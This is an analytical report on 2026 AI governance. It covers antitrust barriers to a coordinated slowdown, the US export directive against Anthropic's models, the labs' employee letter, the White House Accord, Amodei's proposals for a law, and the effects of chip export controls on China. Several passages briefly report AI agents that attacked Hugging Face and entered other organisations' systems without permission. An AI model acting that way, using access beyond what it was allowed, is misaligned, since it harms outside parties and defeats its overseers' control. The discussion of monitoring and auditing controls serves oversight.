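American AI companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict when competitors agree to produce less. A promise by three AI companies not to train larger models for six months could look like such an agreement. A company that breaks the law risks a fine of $100 million or more, its managers risk up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

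A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. A society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that Congress had chosen competition, and that the engineers' belief that competition was dangerous did not entitle them to set that choice aside. AI companies might argue that their products are far more dangerous, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk.

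The law allows other kinds of cooperation. Any company may slow down by itself, and companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them. They can usually share testing methods or write common safety standards, because courts weigh the benefits of such arrangements against the harm to competition. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, although customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve some voluntary agreements for national defence and gives the participants a legal defence. The simplest solution would be a law that set the same limits for everyone, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

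Companies can also influence one another without an agreement. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because employees and customers prefer them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this.

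He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. A company that relies on its lead for influence has a reason not to give it up for safety. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence also encourages its competitors to race, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei replies that Anthropic has given up revenue and "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead many times.

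### Washington's record before July 2026

In 2025 the US government tried to extend its lead. Three days after taking office, Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. His AI Action Plan in July described a race for "global dominance" and relied on leaving companies alone to win it. Supporters of lighter regulation also tried to stop the states from passing AI laws, without offering a federal law to replace them. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, so the United States had some time to spare for safety but did not use it.

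The administration became more cautious in 2026, and Trump issued an executive order on AI. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought the order was too weak. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that he wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

Two days later, on the evening of Friday 12 June, the government intervened much more forcefully. It sent Anthropic an export control directive to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a company statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general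 shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless withdrew both models from every customer to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly work out which users were foreign.

The government's reasons for acting are less clear. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the government's concerns "undefined". The Commerce Department reviewed the security questions with Anthropic's help, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

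The directive is poor evidence that Washington would spend a lead on safety. It restricted who could use two finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones. Because it applied only to foreigners, it looks more like an attempt to protect an American advantage than to slow AI down. It may have slowed Anthropic's research a little, since the company's foreign employees lost access to its best models, and Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But the episode does show that the government can make a leading company withdraw a model within hours.

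### The employees' letter

In June, Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited medium-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic said a pause would last only if all the leading laboratories joined and could show they were complying. On 28 July, nine days after OpenAI's security staff discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several of those laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

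The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control, and wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that they wanted the tools in case slowing down ever became necessary.

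The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, name a level of capability at which a slowdown should start, or propose a law or treaty. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this restraint was deliberate and wise, because people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all sign. Nate Soares of MIRI found the wording too soft, saying that "emerging risks" could mean anything from agents escaping a test to the end of humanity.

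The first version of the letter had 1,224 signatures, and the number had risen to 1,324 when Willison wrote about it on 2 August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. An early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its absence matters more than its size would suggest, because one company developing AI at full speed can undo much of the others' restraint.

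Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, wrote that no company or country was willing to stop unilaterally, so they had to coordinate. Geoff Penington, another signatory from OpenAI, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust problems, among others. Mowshowitz doubted that American developers would be as reckless as possible, but he did not expect them often to be willing to "burn the lead" completely.

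The letter did not slow AI or add any checks, but it showed that senior people at competing companies wanted a way to slow down together. This is weak evidence that they would use one, because supporting preparations costs a company almost nothing, while a slowdown could cost it billions of dollars.

### The pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI slowed some of its work. Mowshowitz reports that by the end of July its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that the company had at least partly halted work so that it could deal with severe alignment problems. OpenAI also delayed some of its largest training runs. It is unclear exactly what work stopped or when the delayed runs resumed. On 29 September, just over ten weeks after the attack ended, the company announced a large set of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

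Those products do not show that training had returned to normal, because a company can sell existing models while it delays new ones. Even so, OpenAI was not generally holding back. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published the day of the product announcements, that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI also postponed selling shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

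This is the summer's clearest case of a company slowing capabilities development, and no law or agreement required it. But OpenAI slowed down because its own systems failed. A company that slows down only after an accident may do so too late if the first serious accident is also the worst one.

In early November, almost two months after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that, according to an outside group, Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the group measured speed, but it fits Anthropic's own account of AI taking over more of its research.

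### Trump and the White House Accord

Amodei's competitors Altman and Elon Musk quickly welcomed his September essay, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed with it, and Washington dismissed the idea as a hoax, according to Parekh.

Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make the dangers worse, but did not want the industry to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. Investors who buy a company for its growth have a reason to oppose a long pause. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its November delays, but that is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay.

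Trump gave little sign in September that he would give up any of the American lead. On September 29 he promised not to "stifle" a technology that he says will be more important than the Industrial Revolution. Basu wrote that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A president who values the lead for its own sake would see a larger one as an achievement to protect, and might be no more willing to spend it on safety.

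Later that day, Trump and senior executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all develop leading models, while Nvidia mainly supplies the chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls that the companies should set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack into other systems.
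2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the whole arrangement and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which competition law permits more readily than a shared limit on training. The accord has no legal force, though its text leaves open making the measures law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

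The accord adds checks but does not slow capabilities. A company could meet every commitment in it while training new models as fast as its chips allowed. If an auditor found a problem that took weeks to fix, the company would decide whether to stop training in the meantime. The checks could still be valuable, because OpenAI's leaders did not know about the July attack while it was happening, and better monitoring might catch the next one sooner. By then, Anthropic had also reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

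### Amodei's proposals for a law

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would do more than the accord and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table describes his five proposals, as Parekh summarises them, and their likely effect on the speed of development.

| Proposal | What it would require | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Small |
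| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block release or further training | Large only if a model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators working inside companies with access like an employee's | Small |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much better model can help to improve the next one | A delay with each major advance |
| Pacing | No training or deployment above set levels of capability unless safety and security have kept up | Possibly a long stop |

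Only the last two are designed mainly to slow development. Pacing could use up the whole American lead if safety research took longer than expected, since the law would slow American companies while Chinese ones continued. Pacing would also require a good way to measure capability, or companies would argue about whether a model had passed the threshold.

Amodei does not want federal rules to replace stricter state laws or to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. He also supports three bills to restrict China's access to chips. Together, his proposals make up the full time-buying plan, with laws to protect the lead and laws to use some of it. A federal law would also bind companies that preferred to race, and it would remove the competition-law problem. But Congress has not passed one, and Trump signed a voluntary accord after resisting calls for new safety rules.

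Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the models from theft. Constantin reports that no safety or security incident caused the delay, which makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's summer pause. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That is true for competition between companies, but Eli Lifland's group estimated that such a delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continues.

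Anthropic is also trying its 14-day waiting period, which exempts safety work and is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. More than 100 employees, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. That is about 2% of the roughly 5,600 employees LinkedIn showed in July, though losing senior people could slow capabilities work disproportionately.

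Anthropic's other steps affect the public more than they affect its research. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. In October, Amodei said the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). Such delays give defenders time to repair software and leave Chinese developers with less to copy. But Anthropic used Mythos internally during the delay, so the delay did not stop it from using the model to build better ones.

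Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time. They are still the strongest evidence so far that a leading American company will slow down somewhat before an accident forces it to.

### What safety rules would cost

Most safety rules use up hardly any of a lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws and a similar federal proposal would require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities, report serious problems and protect whistleblowers.

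Alexander first estimated the cost of testing. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models, at about $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work. He thought training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that paperwork, staff time and delays would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for future rules on outside audits and tracking where chips are.

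If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% increase in costs would reduce the ratio to about 9.8. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a cost increase of *c* uses up a fraction ln(1 + *c*)/ln 10 of that lead. The table applies this formula to several cases. Its last row uses his figure for the effect of large American chip sales to China.

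| Change | US compute advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None |
| Training costs rise by 1% | 9.9 | 2 to 3 days |
| Training costs rise by 2% | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Training costs rise by 10% | 9.1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Training costs double | 5.0 | 4 to 7 months |
| Large chip sales to China | About 2 | 8 to 17 months |

The measured gap between models is only about four to eight months, so a tenfold compute advantage has evidently been worth less time than Alexander assumed. This makes the delay from the rules look even smaller. If the tenfold advantage is worth six months, a 2% increase in costs shortens the lead by less than two days.

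Alexander's estimate is persuasive for the laws he considered. Even if it is too low by a factor of five, the United States could pass them and still be ahead of China. He also suggests that the laws might help the country keep its lead. Security that stops models from escaping or being stolen also protects them from Chinese spies, and tracking chips would make smuggling harder. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would lead Congress to impose much harsher ones.

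The estimate does not cover a deliberate slowdown. Alexander expected the next demands to be audits and chip tracking, but a year later Amodei was asking for compulsory waiting periods and limits on capability. Companies cannot make up for a compulsory wait by buying more chips. Lifland's group estimated that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, at least ten times the few days of lead that a 2% cost increase would take away. By Alexander's own conversion, the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of a tenfold compute advantage. So people who oppose ordinary safety laws because of China are probably mistaken, but their objection is much stronger against a deliberate slowdown.

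The United States could also use up its lead by selling chips to China. Alexander criticises Sacks and others who say that safety rules would help China win but who support selling it advanced chips. Large sales could shorten the US lead by many months, compared with days for the safety rules. Washington tightened some restrictions in November, but it has allowed China to buy some advanced chips under licence, though China has ordered few of them. The government was therefore willing to risk more of its lead for trade than most safety laws would have used up.

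### Whether a narrower lead would have meant less restraint

Supporters of a wide lead can accept all of this and reply that American companies would have been even less careful if China had been equally advanced. Some evidence supports this. DeepSeek's R1 made the gap look small in January 2025, many Americans took it as a reason to race, and the administration published its plan for winning six months later. The employees who signed the July letter also cited competition between countries as a reason nobody slows down.

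In 2026, however, most of the restraint came after the American lead looked smallest. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and OpenAI's partial halt, Amodei's call to slow down, the accord and Anthropic's delay all followed. If the size of the lead had been the main influence, companies should have become less careful. The attack on Hugging Face probably explains why they became more careful, because it made the danger visible just as the gap seemed to close. A wider lead might have produced even more restraint, but one summer can't settle that, because the gap and the visible danger changed together.

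The next few months could provide a better test. If tighter chip controls lengthen the lead to nine months, as Ahmed reported they might, companies should become more willing to wait. Anthropic might extend its 14-day waiting period towards the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, or other companies might adopt one. Either change would be good evidence for the time-buying argument if it happened without another serious accident. If companies instead used the extra months to release better products, that would be evidence against the argument.

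Anthropic's decision in January should also be informative. If OpenAI or Google moves clearly ahead before then, Anthropic will have a commercial reason to start training at once, even if its safety work is unfinished. If Anthropic extends the delay anyway, that would show that a company can hold back without a comfortable lead over its American rivals. If it starts early, that would suggest that the gap between American companies limits restraint more than the gap with China does.

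AI companies' internal records could be better evidence than their public behaviour of whether they would use a lead to improve safety. When executives reject a delay, the minutes or messages may show which competitor they were worried about. A wider national lead could make them more careful if they usually name China, but it would do little if they usually name another American company, unless a law or a lawful agreement slowed the American companies together.

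Congress could also make a promise that outsiders could check, by requiring a waiting period that lengthens as CAISI's estimate of the lead grows, perhaps by one week for each extra month of lead. Companies would then know in advance how much of any new lead they had to spend on safety, and legislators who want a wider lead for the sake of safety would have to vote on whether to use it for that purpose.

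## How China has responded to being behind

Critics of a wide lead expect China to race harder the further it falls behind. US export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a test of this claim. They are Washington's main deliberate step to widen the gap, and it has both tightened and loosened them since 2022. If the critics are right, Chinese companies and officials should have tried harder after each tightening and relaxed a little after each loosening.

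### The controls and what people expected from them

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make advanced chips, to China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, said the aim was to restrict China's ability to obtain such chips, maintain supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. The chip limits would slow Chinese AI soon, and the machine limits would keep Chinese factories from making up the shortage.

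The first version of the export controls required a licence only for chips that exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, so Nvidia made a chip with slower connections, the H800, and sold it legally in China for about seven months. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, changed the thresholds to cover the H800. It also began to require a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS (2023) justified the changes as a way to stop China from modernising its armed forces in threatening ways, so Chinese officials had some reason to see the controls as a military measure.

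Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It has about 15% of the processing power of the H100, Nvidia's best chip in 2023, but plenty of memory, so it is good for running models but poor for training them. The Trump administration stopped sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then let them resume in July. On 8 December Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the US government received a 25% fee. In January BIS began to judge each application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States, and buyers had to prevent unauthorised users from using the chips remotely.

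People disagreed about how these sales would affect the gap. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued in July 2025 that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. On this theory, Huawei would lose customers and the programmers who make its chips usable, and the American lead would last longer. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security and a former White House official, told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that the only addiction Beijing would tolerate was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. He expected China to use American chips to stay competitive until it could replace them.

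BIS's decision, announced in May 2025, not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule drew less attention but may have mattered more. The Biden administration had issued the rule that January, shortly before leaving office. It would have restricted exports of advanced chips to most of the world, partly to keep China from getting them through other countries. Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed a licence to buy the chips, but American law did not cover renting them. A Chinese company could therefore train a model remotely on chips that someone else owned in Malaysia.

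Washington closed most of that route in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following reports of his relationship with a businesswoman at Megaspeed, a cloud company that may have passed chips to China. On 17 November Nvidia said it would stop shipping China even the chips it had permission to sell there.

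### Whether China tried harder

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with ambitious goals for chips. Anthropic cites both programmes in response to the worry that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Although the effort began before the controls, it could still have grown because of them.

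That growth is roughly visible in the fund's three rounds, which raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. This acceleration is consistent with the controls having provoked more spending, but three figures are weak evidence, and the second round also followed a US restriction, coming five months after Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist. iFeng's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) treats that blacklisting in May 2019, rather than the controls of 2022, as the moment when many Chinese technology companies realised how easily they could lose a supplier.

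The export controls probably changed the behavior of Chinese companies more than that of the state. Officials had long wanted companies to use Chinese chips, but the companies preferred Nvidia's. Now some of them are helping to make the Chinese chips usable. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade between the two companies. Huawei needs a leading laboratory to show that its chips work, and DeepSeek, which has leading models, cannot buy the compute it needs. On 30 September, DeepSeek released versions of its basic software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

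By December DeepSeek was serving a substantial amount of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The company published figures for two hours of operation, which it chose itself. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model typically began its answer in less than a third of a second. The work was easier because the system had already processed and stored most of the text in the requests. Still, DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips is the best evidence that the controls changed Chinese behaviour, because it would have had much less reason to rewrite its software if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. It has not given up Nvidia, since the same software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

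Running a model for users is easier than training one. In training, thousands of chips work on one job for weeks and constantly exchange results, so a fault or a slow connection can hold up all of them. Users' requests can go to separate groups of chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with running models for users but were struggling with training. Their success can still help with training, because every Huawei chip used to run models for users can free an Nvidia chip to train the next model.

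Total spending is a poor guide to the effect of the controls. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, 103% more than in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Nvidia's data centre sales, of which H200s for Chinese customers made up less than 1%, rose by 117% in the year to the summer, as iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported. If companies that face no controls are increasing their spending about as fast, the worldwide AI boom, rather than an effort to catch up, probably explains most of the Chinese increase.

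### Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied models

China has responded partly by trying to get around the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek used banned American chips to train what was, as of May, its latest model. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. Rented computing power became a large source of supply. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

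The controls caused the smuggling, since companies don't need to smuggle chips they can buy legally. But smuggling is weak evidence that China is racing harder. A company that gets 10,000 chips through smugglers would presumably have bought at least that many from Nvidia if it could, so it is paying more to pursue the ambition it already had.

Distillation has less to do with the controls. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Copying saves compute, so a chip shortage makes it more attractive, but a company with plenty of chips would also like to copy a better model cheaply. The law professors Arbel and Tokson point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that American companies learn from Chinese ones too. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work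 out how DeepSeek had built it. So Chinese companies would probably keep distilling American models even if Washington ended the controls, as long as the American models were better.

Arbel and Tokson think an American advance can speed up China's progress even if nobody in Beijing feels threatened. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the model showed that letting an AI system reason at length before answering would work on a large scale. Competitors then knew what to aim for, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Whenever a leader shows what is possible, it speeds up its follower, whatever the size of the gap. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because these technologies depend on factories and practical experience. A lead in compute is more like these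 than a lead in methods is.

### Whether the gap closed

The measured gap has not changed much under the export controls. Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and most estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months. Supporters of the controls argue that a country with so many good engineers would have caught up by now if it had enough chips, while critics argue that four years of controls have failed to widen the gap.

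No useful measurement of the gap predates the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after they began. The observed gap is the gap that would have existed anyway, plus the delay from the controls, minus any extra catching up they provoked. Nobody has measured any of these three quantities. The table gives four invented combinations that would each produce the seven-month gap Epoch AI observed.

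| Gap without controls | Delay from controls | Catching up that controls provoked | Observed gap | Net effect of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0 | 0 | 7 months | None |
| 3 months | 4 months | 0 | 7 months | Widened by 4 |
| 5 months | 6 months | 4 months | 7 months | Widened by 2 |
| 9 months | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months | Narrowed by 2 |

Statements by Chinese executives suggest that the last row is the least likely so far. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. According to Anthropic, an executive at a large Chinese cloud company told an interviewer that supplying American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, and did not think imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Executives who want to buy chips have an interest in saying this, while Chinese officials would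 like Washington to think the controls are useless.

The companies' reaction to the November rule is more informative because they were speaking to investors, to whom companies are reluctant to give bad news. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of the company's main model would take longer to train and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected the rule to affect the company's products and services in 2027. Wu also said that Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models, though Alibaba plans to sell shares in its chip business and so has a strong incentive to praise it.

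Losing a third of its compute would multiply China's compute disadvantage by 1.5. At the illustrative rate used earlier, with developers quadrupling their training compute every year, this would set China back about three and a half months (ln 1.5 / ln 4 years). That is close to the increase implied by Ahmed's report that the lead could grow to nine months. The setback would be smaller if Chinese companies found other chips or used their remaining ones better.

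Lau also predicted that the controls would "speed up" the Chinese chip industry. This is consistent with the delays he described, because the new factories come later. Alibaba expects its chip production to increase in 2027 or 2028. The controls could therefore widen the gap for a few years and narrow it afterwards, and whether that is worthwhile depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. Someone who expects them by 2028 should value the delay. Jeffrey Ding, who expects AI to take ten years or more to have a major effect, has good reason to worry more about the factories.

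Money may eventually limit China more than chips do. Rhodium estimates that China's build-out of AI infrastructure is only 15% to 20% of the American level, and Chinese companies' AI laboratories earn less than 8% of what the companies are spending this year. Logan Wright of Rhodium told the New York Times that financing would "be probably more decisive" in the long run. If he is right, observers could attribute a delay to export controls when a lack of revenue was partly responsible. The two causes are hard to separate, since a laboratory with too few chips cannot serve enough customers to pay for more.

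### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

China might be making this effort to put AI in every factory, hospital and office, without trying to build superintelligence. Its reaction to an American lead would then depend on whether it believed in superintelligence.

China's official plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan's numerical targets are for adoption, so a country could meet them with models some months behind the best. Even Chhabra, who thinks Beijing wants to dominate the most important technologies, told the Senate that China was "expressly focused on adoption", including in robotics.

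At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said China had to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra reads this as a commitment to catch up with and overtake the United States. But Xi also told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. Both remarks are consistent with wanting China to be strong and self-reliant in a valuable technology, and neither shows that he expects one decisive invention that China must develop first.

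Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Wu said in September 2025 that Alibaba's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence able to improve itself and surpass humans, and Liang has long said that DeepSeek aims to build human-level AI. Company leaders also make these statements to attract researchers and investors. But American progress comes from companies too, so a Chinese company could reach superintelligence even if its government had not decided to race.

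Beijing's use of its resources is probably better evidence of its aims than anyone's statements. A government that thought its survival depended on building superintelligence first would probably gather scarce chips into one project, fund it directly and take every American chip on offer. China has spread its chips over many competing companies. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now spend more cash than they bring in, and officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 when Washington allowed it. This looks like a long campaign for self-sufficiency by a government willing to accept slower models now to have its own chip supply later.

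That evidence is limited because China can't get enough chips to match American spending even if it wanted to, and because a secret project would not show up in the accounts of listed companies. By the same standard, the American government is hardly racing either, since it has not pooled its companies' chips and has approved chip sales to China. Specialists also disagree about China's aims. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and Ding expects AI to matter through slow adoption, whereas Anthropic thinks the Chinese Communist Party badly wants China to lead the world in AI. On balance, the public evidence suggests that Beijing mainly wants adoption and independence, while a few Chinese companies are trying for more.

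If the Chinese government does not expect superintelligence, today's US lead provokes it less than critics fear. It has little reason to start a war over who builds superintelligence, and it may regard being six months behind as an ordinary commercial problem. Arbel and Tokson worry that American talk of a race could change this by making defensive investment look aggressive, so that each country's spending gives the other a reason to spend more. A sudden and visible American advance could have the same effect. When Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do, one Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. One analyst's alarm does not mean that Chinese policy has changed, but it shows how a demonstration might change it.

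A larger lead may also be less necessary than its supporters think. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead assumes that Chinese developers would keep going at full speed and that Beijing would exploit a temporary advantage. If Chinese developers mostly follow American work and their government mostly wants applications, the US would lose less by slowing down. It would be unsafe to rely on this for long, because China could mobilise quickly if its leaders changed their minds, as Brundage and Werner warn. If an American pause let Chinese companies catch up, it might convince those leaders that the goal was within reach.

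### What the loosening shows so far

The sales that Trump allowed in 2025 could have tested both sides' predictions, but few chips reached China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the three months to October 2025. It shipped the first H200s to China in the summer of 2026. By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, although Washington had approved up to 100,000 per Chinese company. The delay came even though the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

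Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported that sales then rose to $2.4 billion in a single quarter before Nvidia stopped them. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would buy about 80,000 H200s, with roughly the processing power of the Horinger data centre. This would be less than 3% of the three million chips that the Council on Foreign Relations had considered.

These sales came too late to explain why the gap seemed to shrink in July, because Moonshot must have trained Kimi K3 before most of the H200s arrived. Opponents therefore cannot yet show that the sales helped China catch up. Any effect should appear in models released in 2027, but by then the November restrictions will be having the opposite effect. Dropping the Diffusion Rule may have helped China more, since it left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad for another 18 months, though Alibaba and ByteDance might have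 found other ways to get compute under the rule.

The evidence doesn't support Lutnick's theory either. Chinese companies were no less interested in domestic chips after the H200 went on sale. DeepSeek released its software for Huawei's chips that September, in the middle of Nvidia's best quarter for licensed sales. The 80,000 chips may have been too few to change anybody's plans, or the drive for self-sufficiency may no longer depend on what Washington allows. Chinese companies also had good reason to doubt that the supply would last, and Nvidia ended it within months of the first deliveries. Offering to sell chips again may not reassure China after the United States has already cut it off once.
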